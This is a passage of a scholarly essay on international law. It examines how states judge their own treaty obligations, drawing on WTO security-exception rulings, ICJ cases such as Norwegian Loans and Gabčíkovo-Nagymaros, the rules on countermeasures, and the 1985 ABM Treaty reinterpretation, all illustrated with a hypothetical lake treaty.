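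The weak point was appointments to the Appellate Body, which require consensus, so a single WTO member can block them. The United States did so for several years, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body dropped to one member, too few to hear a case. The last member left in November 2020. A losing state may still appeal, though, and the rules forbid the adoption of a panel's report until the appeal is finished, which cannot happen while the Appellate Body is empty. The losing state can therefore lawfully stop a ruling from becoming binding, which leaves the parties with a non-binding report and their own readings of their obligations.

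In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of WTO Appellate Body members for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The count had reached 102 by 24 November, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). That day Colombia, speaking for 132 members, again proposed to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused. At the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel on two American duties, one of 25 percent on nearly all its products and one of 12.5 percent linked to allegations of forced labour. The United States blocked this first request. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, but if it wins, the United States can appeal to an Appellate Body that has no members to hear the case.

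Some members have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators instead, and members have discussed making panel reports final. The WTO's General Council met in October but made no decision on reform (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

### Freedom to breach or distrust of the judge

The United States says it objects to how the judges behaved. It told the November meeting that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Other governments suspect it wants to impose tariffs without answering for them. Either motive would lead it to vote against new judges, so the vote alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

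A government's conduct can show whether it distrusts a particular court or wants freedom to breach its obligations. If it distrusts the court, it should be willing to accept a different one, or the same one with tighter limits. It should also complain about bad reasoning in cases it won as well as those it lost, and keep obeying rulings while it presses for reform. A government that wants freedom to breach will find fault with every judge proposed, and its objections will tend to appear when it expects to lose.

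The American record has evidence of both. The United States was one of the two heaviest users of the system, which would be odd for a state that wanted no judge. Administrations of both parties complained about the judges, and the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of an Appellate Body member in 2016. But many of the complaints concerned anti-dumping duties, on which the United States kept losing. In late 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision that restated the limits Washington said the judges had ignored. The United States rejected it, arguing that nobody had explained why the judges had ignored those limits, which is a fair objection if one thinks the judges could not be corrected.

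Distrust of the Appellate Body does not easily explain why the United States has also blocked panel reports, which were written by different people, by appealing them to the Appellate Body when it could no longer hear cases. These include reports on tariffs the United States had justified by national security. It has also not joined the substitute arbitration arrangement. The evidence since 2019 therefore points more towards a wish to be free of outside judgment, although a government may sincerely believe that panels have adopted the Appellate Body's errors.

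States that refuse to go to court because they distrust the judges are sometimes sincere. The Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov argued in the 1920s that no impartial arbiter could exist between communist and capitalist states. The Soviet government had some reason to think so, since almost all the judges it would have faced came from capitalist countries. Lauterpacht devoted a chapter to the problem, in which he examined how judges had voted in cases involving their own countries and how states might improve the way they elected judges.

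The most informative way to test whether a state refuses a court out of distrust is to offer a judge whom that state helps to choose. France and the United States accepted such an arrangement in 1978, when each had a national among the three arbitrators. If Northland rejects the International Court of Justice but accepts a panel of three hydrologists, including its own nominee, Southland should believe that Northland distrusted the court. If Northland refuses the hydrologists too, distrust is a poor explanation, unless the panel would need to see information that Northland has reason to keep secret.

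## Whether a court can later overturn a state's judgement in its own cause

Suppose Northland accepts the three hydrologists only after pumping through two dry summers on its own reading of the treaty. The hydrologists must decide how much weight that reading deserves. A government that took Kellogg's 1928 position would tell them to accept it. Gross would want them to decide the question afresh, because Northland's reading never bound Southland. Lauterpacht would have wanted them involved from the start.

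International judges have rarely had the chance to choose between these positions. When they have, the outcome has depended on a few words in the clause at issue and whether they concerned the state's duties or the court's power.

### A reservation that defeated the state that wrote it

From 1885 Norway and two Norwegian banks sold bonds in France and elsewhere. France maintained that the bonds were repayable in gold. Norway had stopped exchanging its banknotes for gold at various times since 1914, and a 1923 law let debtors postpone payment if a creditor refused the notes at their nominal gold value. The two governments corresponded about this for thirty years before France sued.

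France and Norway had both made declarations accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. France had excluded matters essentially within its national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic". Norway's declaration had no such exception, but Norway could rely on France's because the declarations applied reciprocally. It said that it understood the loans to fall within its own national jurisdiction. The judges found by twelve votes to three that they had no jurisdiction, according to the Court's summary, *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957). They did not consider whether Norway's understanding was reasonable. They also did not consider whether the French exception was valid, since neither government had challenged it.

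Lauterpacht (1957), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, agreed that the case had to fail, but on the different ground that France had never validly accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Court's Statute requires the judges to settle any dispute about their jurisdiction. A government may accept very little of that jurisdiction, but it cannot decide, after being sued, whether the case falls within what it accepted.

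He also applied his 1933 argument to the French declaration and concluded that France "has undertaken no obligation". He compared the declaration to a contract with a potestative condition, which depends purely on the debtor's will. French law treats such a promise as void.

One objection to that reasoning is that it would also make every treaty without a court void. Lauterpacht answered that such treaties are valid, because neither party to an ordinary treaty has a right to decide its meaning in a way "which the other party is bound to accept". This is essentially Gross's distinction between interpreting and deciding. On this later view, the lake treaty binds Northland even if no judge can ever hear the case, which is a more moderate position than Lauterpacht's 1933 book suggests.

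Norway itself had suggested a softer rule, under which a government must use such a reservation in good faith and the Court could ignore a flagrant abuse. Lauterpacht had taken a similar view in a 1953 report to the International Law Commission but now gave it up. He argued that a duty of good faith has legal meaning only if someone impartial can find that a state has broken it, and the governments that wrote these reservations had kept that decision for themselves as well. In any case, a government can call almost any dispute domestic without obvious dishonesty, because most of what a state does happens on its own territory. Argentina had argued this way in 1955 when it refused to go to court over territory in Antarctica.

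Lauterpacht considered deleting the offending words and keeping the rest of the French declaration, but decided against it because governments plainly regarded the words as essential. The formula came from the United States Senate, which had insisted on it in 1946. India and South Africa had cancelled earlier declarations to add it.

The Court as a whole has never adopted his reasoning, so *Norwegian Loans* remains the one ruling in which a state's statement alone settled the matter. Self-judgement worked against France, though, because a clause it had written for its own protection kept it from using the Court. France dropped the clause in 1959.

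### "Necessary" and "considers necessary"

In *Norwegian Loans* the disputed words determined whether the court had jurisdiction. In the later cases the judges already had jurisdiction, and a state argued that a treaty exception excused what it had done.

During the 1980s the United States backed rebels in Nicaragua, mined Nicaraguan ports and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua relied partly on a 1956 friendship treaty, but the treaty did not preclude measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests". In 1986 the judges compared this wording with Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, which exempts action that a state "considers necessary" for its security. Because the 1956 treaty did not include the word "considers", the judges held that whether a measure is necessary is "not purely a question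 for the subjective judgment of the party", and that a measure must do more than tend to protect security.

The mining could not possibly meet that test. The embargo also failed it, because the United States had been criticising Nicaragua's policies for years and the judges had nothing before them to explain why those policies had become a threat to American security in May 1985. The United States had by then stopped taking part in the case, so it offered no explanation.

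The word "purely" left some room for the state's own view, and the United States tried to use it in its next case. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both laid mines in the Persian Gulf. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later American warships attacked two Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 a mine damaged the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts*, and four days later the US Navy attacked two more platform complexes. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty with almost the same security clause as the Nicaraguan treaty.

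The United States argued that a party applying the clause in good faith should have a "measure of discretion". The International Court of Justice (2003) did not decide that point. It reasoned that the parties could not have meant the clause to excuse an unlawful use of force, so an armed attack had to meet the general law of self-defence, in which the requirement of necessity is "strict and objective". The judges then examined the American case as they would any other. They found too little evidence that Iran had fired the missile, and evidence about the mine that was "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". They also noted that the United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines but apparently never about military activity on the platforms. The navy had attacked one platform only as a "target of opportunity", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the attack was necessary.

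The judges overturned the American judgement about security, but Iran still lost its claim, so the United States owed nothing. The Court's summary, *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), explains that the 1955 treaty protected only commerce between the two countries' territories. The platforms hit in the first attack were under repair after Iraqi attacks and producing nothing, and by the time of the second attack an American embargo had ended direct trade in crude oil.

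The case involved force, so it did not settle how much discretion a state has over peaceful measures. In March 2023, in another dispute under the same treaty, the Court was willing to allow the United States some discretion over an order freezing Iranian assets, but found that the government had not convincingly shown the order to be necessary for its security. Under a clause that says only "necessary", then, a court will hear a government's reasons and may allow it some discretion, but the government has to produce evidence.

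### Good faith and the Borrel file

The Court first had to apply an express self-judging clause to a state's treaty duties in *Djibouti v. France*. Bernard Borrel, a French judge, died in Djibouti in 1995, and both countries investigated. In November 2004 a judge in Djibouti asked France for its 35-volume file under a 1986 convention on mutual assistance in criminal matters. Article 2(c) of the convention allows a state to refuse a request if it "considers that execution of the request is likely to prejudice" its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. Article 17 requires reasons for any refusal.

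In January 2005 the French justice minister's office wrote that it had asked for all steps to be taken to send a copy of the file by the end of February. Twelve days later Sophie Clément, the investigating judge in Paris, refused to hand it over. She wrote in an internal note that the file contained declassified intelligence documents and that releasing it would seriously compromise French interests and the safety of French agents. In June the French ambassador told Djibouti only that France was "not in a position to comply". Djibouti first received Clément's reasons in July 2007, in France's written defence.

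In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the International Court of Justice held that France had "a very considerable discretion" but had to exercise it in good faith. The Court took this to mean that France must show that its reasons fell within those the convention allows. It accepted that Clément's reasons did, without asking whether releasing the file would have endangered anyone.

The judges were stricter about the duty to explain. A state does not meet that duty if the other side learns the reasons only during a lawsuit, and merely citing Article 2(c) would not have been enough. A brief explanation lets the refusing state show its good faith and may help the other state reword its request. France had therefore breached Article 17, but the judges treated this as separate from its right to refuse, so it could keep the file. Djibouti obtained a declaration of the breach, which the Court's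 press release, *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2008), describes as "appropriate satisfaction".

This is a weak form of review, because a competent lawyer can nearly always phrase a refusal so that it mentions security. The New Zealand judge Kenneth Keith wanted a stricter test. Keith (2008), in *Declaration of Judge Keith*, accepted that the Court's power was "very limited" and that it should not itself weigh the danger to France. But he thought good faith also requires a state to use its discretion for the purpose for which the treaty gives it, and to ignore irrelevant matters.

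Clément's note seemed to Keith to fail that test. She complained that Djibouti's investigation looked like an abuse of process and that a Djiboutian official had ignored a summons. Neither complaint concerned French security. She did not explain why France could not remove the 25 sensitive notes, about fifty pages, and send the rest. The defence minister had not opposed a partial handover. France's counsel told the Court that the secret information ran through the whole file, but admitted that he had not seen the notes. Keith concluded that France had yet to make a lawful decision, though he would not have ordered it to release anything.

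Keith's test is the better one. It lets the state assess the danger, as the clause requires, but still lets judges check its reasons. Suppose the lake treaty lets Northland pump whenever it "considers this necessary for public health", but its health ministry's papers discuss only watering golf courses. Under Keith's test, Northland would lose, and the judges would not have to decide how much water public health needs. Under the majority's approach, it would probably win if the official notice mentioned health.

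Lauterpacht had denied in 1957 that judges could test whether a state invoked a self-judging reservation in good faith. The Court did not contradict him here, because Article 2(c) gave France discretion over its files but not over the Court's jurisdiction. France also conceded in argument that a state might abuse such discretion.

### What a state may judge under the trade security exception

The GATT clause that the judges had mentioned in 1986 came before a World Trade Organization panel three decades later. *Separating the Political from the Economic* (2021) describes the panel's report as the first formal analysis of the clause. Ukraine complained in 2016 about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia from Ukraine towards Central Asia. Russia invoked Article XXI(b)(iii), which covers action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests"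 and takes "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". It argued that the panel had no power to review its invocation of the clause.

The dispute depended on how much of the exception the words "which it considers" apply to. They might apply only to whether the action is necessary, or also to which security interests are essential, or even to whether there is an emergency. In its 2019 report, the WTO panel accepted that the grammar allowed the widest reading but rejected it. The treaty lists three situations in which a member may use the exception, concerning nuclear materials, military supplies, and war or emergency. The list is meant to limit the member's discretion, which it could not do if the member could decide for itself that one of the situations had arisen.

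The panel also thought that an outsider can establish whether there is a war or an emergency. It defined an emergency broadly, to include latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic quarrels do not count unless they raise concerns about defence or public order. The American negotiators who proposed the clause in the 1940s were thinking particularly of the years from 1939 to 1941, when their country was not yet at war but was taking measures to protect itself.

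Like Lauterpacht, the panel used the idea of a potestative condition. It said the widest reading would make a member's trade obligations depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will of that Member", which would defeat the purpose of a system meant to be predictable. It distinguished *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* because the clauses in those cases lacked the self-judging words.

The opening words of the clause leave the remaining questions to the member, and the panel required the member to judge them in good faith. The full test divides the questions between the member and the panel as follows.

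| Element | Who judges | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War or an emergency exists | The panel | Objective fact |
| The state acted during it | The panel | Comparison of dates |
| Which security interests are essential | The state | Good faith, with enough explanation to show that the interests are genuine |
| The action relates to those interests | The state, within limits | The link must not be implausible |
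| The action is necessary | The state | No further review |

The further an emergency is from actual war, the more a state has to explain its interests. Russia had said very little about its interests, but that was enough because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 had been so close to war. The UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict, and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The WTO panel thought it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency, so a state can rely on one that it may have caused. Restricting traffic from Ukraine was also a plausible way to protect the border. Russia therefore won, which the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* describes as unusual for the accused state in a WTO dispute.

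The objective half of this test is looser than it sounds, because almost any large power could find some tension to point to. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a trade lawyer's blog post from the month of the ruling, suggested that "heightened tension or crisis" might describe the position of the United States at the time.

### The American reply

The United States has long maintained that Article XXI is not justiciable. It reads "which it considers" as governing the whole clause, so that a panel can only record that a member has invoked the exception. In 2018 it imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium under Section 232, a domestic law on imports that threaten national security.

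China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey each brought a complaint, and in December 2022 the panels found against the United States in all four cases. They too treated the existence of an emergency as something for a panel to determine. They did not think that global excess steelmaking capacity, the main problem behind the tariffs, was grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The United States replied that it would keep the tariffs and that the WTO had no authority to second-guess its members' judgements about security. It then appealed to the empty Appellate Body, so the reports never became binding. The 2019 blog post had predicted that the United States would probably not comply with such a ruling.

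The American reading has some support. The *Traffic in Transit* panel admitted that the article's wording allows it, and found no common understanding among governments that would rule it out. A government might also reasonably doubt that three trade specialists in Geneva can assess a military threat, but the panels' test leaves that assessment to the government. The panel decides whether there was a war or something like one, which is mostly a matter of public record. The American reading also gives the list of three situations no legal effect, which makes it hard to see why the negotiators wrote it.

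Under these rulings, what a tribunal can review depends on the verb negotiators choose and where they put it in the sentence. If the lake treaty allows pumping "when necessary for public health", a tribunal can decide whether the pumping was necessary. If it allows pumping that a party "considers necessary for public health in time of drought", Northland judges the necessity, but the tribunal can still find that there was no drought. To prevent review of the drought as well, the drafters have to say so unmistakably. The United States did this in its 2006 trade agreement with Peru, where a footnote requires a tribunal to find that the security exception applies whenever a party invokes it. Under such a footnote, a party would probably succeed even if it invoked the exception in bad faith.

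### Which disputes reach a judge

All these rulings come from disputes in which a court had jurisdiction, and such disputes are not a fair sample of the rest. *Djibouti v. France* is the clearest example. Djibouti could not compel France to appear. According to the Court's summary of the judgment, Djibouti filed its case in January 2006 and invited France to consent, and the Court took no action until France agreed that summer. France consented only for that dispute and "strictly within the limits of the claims", so the judges refused to hear complaints Djibouti later added about arrest warrants for two of its officials. It was the first time the Court had decided the merits of a case that began with such an invitation. A government that had refused the file for a shameful reason could have withheld its consent, and the Court could not have ruled on the refusal.

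The other respondents had less choice, which makes their cases more informative. The United States had to answer Iran because of a dispute clause in a treaty it had signed when the Shah was an ally, and Russia had accepted panels when it joined the WTO. But these treaties were about commerce, and governments include courts in such treaties partly because they do not expect disputes over national survival to arise under them. They have seldom included courts in arms control treaties.

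Governments also react to losing by withdrawing from the Court's jurisdiction. The United States gave up its general acceptance of that jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case, and in 2018 it announced that it was leaving the 1955 treaty with Iran. A count of rulings will therefore understate how often states act on readings that a judge would reject. Nobody can say by how much, because some governments with good reasons for their actions also stay away from court to keep their intelligence secret.

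The possibility that a judge will one day see its files may still influence a government. France's refusal survived because Clément had written down her reasons. If Northland is confident that no hydrologist will ever review its decision to keep pumping, it has much less reason to check whether the lake is safe or to record why it thought so.

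## What a state may do to others on the strength of its own reading

When Northland keeps pumping, it judges its own duties. Southland makes a different kind of judgement if it decides that Northland has broken the lake treaty and retaliates by breaking a promise of its own. Suppose a separate treaty keeps Southland's railway open to Northland's freight, and Southland closes the line until the pumps stop. That breaches the railway treaty unless Southland has an excuse, and it has one only if Northland actually broke the lake treaty. A government that only protests does nothing unlawful if it is mistaken about the lake, but one that closes the railway because of the same mistake breaches the railway treaty.

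Some unfriendly acts need no legal justification. If no treaty covered the railway, Southland could close it for any reason or none. Lawyers call a lawful but unfriendly act retorsion. Other examples are ending voluntary aid and breaking off diplomatic relations. A government that is unsure of its facts has good reason to look first for something it can withhold without breaking a promise.

### The conditions for countermeasures

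Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the rules for retaliation that breaks an international obligation. Governments and courts rely heavily on these articles, even though they are not a treaty.

Southland may close the line only if Northland has actually broken an obligation it owes Southland, and Southland may act only against Northland. If a third state, Westland, has a treaty right to use the railway, Southland still owes Westland passage. A Westland company that merely loses business because Northland's exports have stopped has no legal claim.

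The closure must also be meant to make Northland stop and repair the damage, not to punish it. Southland must reopen the line once Northland complies. As far as possible, it must also choose measures it can undo, so it may stop the trains but should not tear up the track.

Under Article 51 the response must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. Southland need not withhold the same kind of thing that Northland withheld, and often it could not. But the Commission thought a response in the same field was more likely to be proportionate.

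Article 50 rules out some responses, however clear the breach. Southland may not use force, so it cannot bomb the pumping station. It may not suspend fundamental human rights, humanitarian rules against reprisals or any other peremptory norm. Nor may it endanger Northland's diplomats, who would otherwise be exposed to retaliation for their government's conduct. It must also follow any procedure that applies for settling the dispute, because that procedure is a way to test its claim.

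Before acting, Southland must call on Northland to comply, announce its decision to act and offer to negotiate. But it may first take urgent steps to preserve its rights, such as freezing assets that Northland could move overnight. It must suspend the measures if the breach has stopped and a tribunal that can bind both states has the case.

### Who pays for an honest mistake

A state taking countermeasures must be right about the breach, even if it meets every other condition. The International Law Commission (2001) wrote in its commentary that such a state "acts at its peril" if its view turns out to be unfounded, and it rejected reading the *Air Services* award to mean that a sincere belief is enough.

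Suppose both governments accept 3.7 metres as the limit, Southland's gauge shows 3.6, and Southland closes the railway in August. In spring a joint survey finds that the gauge had been reading 30 centimetres too low. Northland had not broken the treaty, so the closure was not a lawful countermeasure. Although Southland acted honestly and the closure was moderate and reversible, it violated the railway treaty from the first day. Southland owes Northland compensation for the lost freight. During those months Northland was the injured state and could have taken countermeasures, which Southland would have seen as a second wrong by Northland.

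Southland might owe less if Northland had contributed to the loss. Article 39 takes account of an injured state's wilful or negligent conduct, and Southland could argue that Northland had refused for months to share its own readings. The two states could dispute whether withholding information counts as such conduct.

The strict rule follows from Gross's distinction between interpreting and deciding, and it gives governments a reason to check their gauges. But the rule is hard on the state with less information. Northland knows how much water it pumps, while Southland has to infer the amount from across the lake. A cautious Southland may not respond to a real breach that it cannot prove, which gives Northland a reason to keep its records private.

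### Suspending or ending the treaty itself

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention separately allows one party to a two-party treaty to invoke the other's material breach as a ground for suspending or ending the treaty, subject to the procedure in Article 65. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

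| | Retorsion | Countermeasure | Article 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the other state must have done | Nothing unlawful | Broken an obligation owed to the responding state | Committed a material breach of the same treaty |
| What the responding state may withhold | Anything it never owed | Performance under any treaty, outside the excluded areas | Performance under the breached treaty |
| What happens to the treaty | Nothing | It stays in force | It is suspended or ends |
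| If the responding state is wrong about the breach | It owes nothing | It is liable | The treaty continues, and non-performance breaches it |

Article 60 would do little for Southland, because suspending the lake treaty would free Southland to pump as well, and the fish would die sooner. The remedy suits treaties in which each side provides a benefit that it can withhold from the other.

If a treaty has many parties, those other than the violator may suspend or end it by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because if one state secretly rearms, the others cannot safely stay disarmed towards any state.

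### Hungary and Czechoslovakia on the Danube

In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice applied all these rules to two governments that had each acted on their own judgement.

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams, canals and power stations on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. The larger power station would be at Gabčíkovo, on the Czechoslovak side, and a smaller one at Nagymaros in Hungary. The states would share costs and electricity equally. The treaty named no judge for disputes, which would go to delegates of the two governments and then to the governments themselves.

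Under the plan, Gabčíkovo would release water in surges at peak demand, and the Nagymaros dam would even out the flow. Hungary came to fear for the wetlands and for the riverside wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. In May 1989, three months after agreeing to speed up the project, it suspended work at Nagymaros, and in October it abandoned the dam. Czechoslovakia's president also called the project a "totalitarian, gigomaniac monument", but the power station at Gabčíkovo already existed.

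After two years of fruitless talks, Czechoslovakia began work in November 1991 on a substitute dam at Čunovo, entirely on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. On 23 October Czechoslovakia began to close the river, sending 80 to 90 percent of the water into the canal to Gabčíkovo. Hungary applied to the Court the same day, though it admitted that the Court had no jurisdiction. Five days later, with the European Commission mediating, the two governments agreed to accept a ruling. By the time the judges ruled, Slovakia had taken Czechoslovakia's place.

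Hungary pleaded necessity to justify stopping work. This defence excuses a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The judges rejected Hungary's justification by fourteen votes to one. They accepted that its environment was an essential interest, but held that a state pleading necessity is "not the sole judge" of whether it meets the conditions. They did not decide whose scientists were right, but found that Hungary's own repeated requests for more research showed the danger was uncertain. Fear of a possible danger is not enough, and a distant danger can count as imminent only if it is certain to arrive. Hungary also had other, more expensive options, such as adding gravel to the eroding riverbed and treating river water for Budapest.

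Czechoslovakia was right that Hungary had broken the treaty, and it had asked Hungary many times to resume work. The diversion failed as a countermeasure because it was disproportionate. Hungary had agreed to divert the river in a scheme that both states would run and profit from, which did not entitle Czechoslovakia to take most of a shared river for itself. Five of the fifteen judges disagreed. One of them, Vereshchetin (1997, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*), argued that a countermeasure need not be the only means available, because that test belongs to the plea of necessity. But he agreed that the tribunal determines whether an act is a countermeasure, and that the state's own belief does not settle the question.

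Hungary's attempt to end the treaty also failed. The judges held that building the substitute dam was only preparation, and that Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the water, five months after Hungary's notice of termination. They added that Hungary's own earlier breach had led to the dam and so had prejudiced its right to end the treaty over it. They also held that the two sides' breaches had not brought the treaty to an end.

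The ruling on timing is the hardest to accept, because Hungary was responding to an announced plan. In April 1992 the Czechoslovak prime minister had said that the river would be dammed at the end of October. Six judges voted against the finding that Czechoslovakia was entitled to start building. The majority's rule prevents a state from ending a treaty over a threat that its neighbour may never carry out. Having to wait is much less tolerable when the damage would come all at once and be permanent than when the neighbour could later turn the river back.

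Both states owed compensation, and the judges suggested that they cancel their claims against each other. The judges declined to order Slovakia to demolish the dam at Čunovo, which they thought would be "out of touch with reality", and they saw no point in building the one at Nagymaros any more. The treaty was still in force, so the two states had to run Čunovo jointly unless they agreed otherwise. The judges said that facts created by wrongful conduct do not determine the law. Even so, Hungary did not have to build the dam it had unlawfully abandoned, and Slovakia kept a working power station.

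### Whether states that the breach did not injure may respond

Suppose Westland has also joined the lake treaty, to help preserve the fishery, but takes no water from the lake. Under Article 48 of the Commission's articles, Westland may demand that Northland stop and make amends to those it has harmed, because the obligation protects a collective interest. Every state has the same right if the obligation is owed to the world as a whole, as the ban on aggression is. The law is unsettled on whether Westland may also take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves its right to take "lawful measures" without specifying which measures are lawful.

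The Commission left the question open because it found little practice, and what it found was ambiguous. In 1998 European governments banned Yugoslav flights because of the crisis in Kosovo. Britain's aviation treaty with Yugoslavia required a year's notice, and Britain first prepared to give it. Britain then stopped the flights at once, explaining that President Milošević had forfeited the right to notice "on moral and political grounds". A government confident of a legal right to retaliate would probably have claimed it. When the Netherlands suspended an aid treaty with Suriname in 1982 over human rights violations, it relied on a fundamental change of circumstances rather than a right to retaliate.

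Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made the question urgent. The European External Action Service's *Third Party Countermeasures under International Law* (2022), a paper for European Union governments, started from the accepted view that the invasion was an act of aggression. It was harder to determine how states other than Ukraine could respond, especially what they could do with the Russian state assets they had frozen. Just Security's *Transferring Russian Assets to Compensate Ukraine* considers that a transfer could meet most of the conditions for countermeasures, but notes disagreement over whether states other than Ukraine may take them. According to a later Just Security article, the United States Congress authorised the president to confiscate such assets, while legal objections stalled European loans based on them.

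The Kyiv School of Economics (2024), which has an obvious interest in the answer, argues that extensive practice supports collective countermeasures. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) finds the evidence insufficient so far, though it sees growing support. Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, is more sceptical, and would require proof that states believe the law permits them to adopt otherwise wrongful sanctions. That demand is reasonable, because a list of sanctions may show only that states are willing to put pressure on a violator, not that they claim a right to breach their obligations to it. As *Countermeasures of Others* points out, many sanctions violate no right of the target, and governments may not admit it when theirs do.

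### Whether self-help favours the strong

The Commission conceded that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states makes this worse. If Southland gets most of its electricity from Northland, Northland can respond to a breach by cutting the supply, but if Southland responds to one by closing a railway, Northland's exporters may barely notice.

Defenders of countermeasures reply that a ban would favour the violator. Northland could drain the lake, refuse to let any judge decide the dispute, and still insist that Southland keep the railway open. A ban might even hurt weak states most. A powerful state could still use retorsion, such as withholding loans and aid that it never promised, whereas a weak one may have little to withhold except what it owes by treaty.

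This is a good argument against a ban, but it does not show that self-help works well. Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube mainly changed who had the water while the case went on. It came five days before the agreement to go to court, which might suggest that the pressure led to the agreement, but Hungary had already proposed a new treaty in November 1989 that would have let either side take later disputes to arbitration or the Court.

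A fairer rule would let a state retaliate only if it also offered to put the dispute before a judge. The International Law Commission thought its articles could not create compulsory procedures for such disputes and left that to states, which can write such a rule into a treaty, as WTO members did when they required authorisation before retaliation. The lake treaty could let Southland close the railway only after a panel had checked the gauges, and set a deadline so that Northland could not stall by refusing to appoint its panel member.

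Allowing uninjured states to join in would help a weak state that had powerful friends. It would also mean more governments judging for themselves, possibly from the same evidence. If Westland and three other parties closed their ports to Northland because of Southland's faulty gauge, Northland would suffer five sets of unlawful measures, counting Southland's, for a breach it never committed.

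## Treaties whose parties disagreed about what the words meant

Hungary and Slovakia got a ruling on their Danube dispute only because both agreed to go to court. The nuclear powers have not done that for their main arms treaties, so a dispute over the wording lasts until a party gives way or the treaty ends. Two such disputes are well documented. In one, the United States changed its reading of a missile-defence treaty and later changed it back. In the other, over the ban on nuclear tests, governments use the same words but may mean different things by them.

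### Lasers in a treaty written for rockets

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against each other's long-range missiles. The idea was that a country without such a defense has less reason to strike first, and its rival has less reason to build more missiles. In Article V, reprinted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, each party undertook "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile platforms on land.

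In 1972 an ABM system meant interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. The negotiators knew that lasers might replace these, and addressed this in a side text, Agreed Statement D. According to a summary by NTI, an American arms control group, if someone created systems "based on other physical principles", the two governments would discuss specific limits on them in the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met in private to handle questions about the treaty. The Commission could settle what the treaty meant only if both governments agreed, which made it a working example of Gross's composite organ.

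Article V seems to forbid testing a laser that shoots down missiles from orbit, because such a laser is space-based. But Statement D leaves lasers for later discussion, which is odd if Article V had already banned the most important ones.

Under the traditional or "narrow" reading, Article V covers every space-based or mobile system, whatever the technology, while Statement D covers only fixed land-based systems, the one kind the treaty let each side keep. On this reading, each side could test a fixed land-based laser but could not deploy it without a further agreement.

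The "broad" reading starts from Article II, which defines an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. If that list is the definition, a laser is not an ABM system, and only Statement D applies to it, not Article V. Because Statement D does not mention testing, either side could then test lasers in orbit, though not deploy them. Defenders of the narrow reading reply that the word "currently" shows that the list describes the systems of 1972 and does not limit what counts as an ABM system.

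### The reinterpretation of 1985

In 1983 President Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against Soviet missiles, much of which would have been in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the broad reading on the television programme *Meet the Press*. According to Harbour, the announcement surprised even the Secretary of State, George Shultz.

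Abraham Sofaer, a former federal judge who was the State Department's legal adviser, based the legal case on the secret record of the negotiations. He thought it showed that the Americans had proposed a ban on futuristic space systems and the Soviets had never accepted it. On that view, the United States would be observing a ban that did not bind the Soviet Union.

Moscow rejected the new reading. At the Geneva arms talks it was demanding an even wider ban, on both research and testing of what it called "space-strike arms", according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. This weakened Sofaer's argument. Even if Soviet negotiators had refused to accept the narrow rule in 1972, their government was now publicly insisting on it, and could hardly have tested a space laser later and claimed that it had never agreed to the rule.

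Congress and the NATO allies objected too. Within days the administration compromised, saying that the broad reading was fully justified but that the missile-defence programme would keep to the narrow one.

The compromise hardly restricted the United States at first. An internal paper, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, advised that the traditional interpretation was enough for the planned five-year, $26 billion programme, even if Congress funded it in full. The paper also questioned whether the United States would gain from reading single sentences in isolation, which Soviet lawyers could do too, and recommended preserving the case that a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty.

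### What stopped the tests

The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and several senators thought the administration's new reading turned it into a different treaty. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) describes how Sam Nunn, William Cohen and two colleagues spent many months getting the negotiating record from the administration, which wanted the Senate to accept the new reading without seeing the record.

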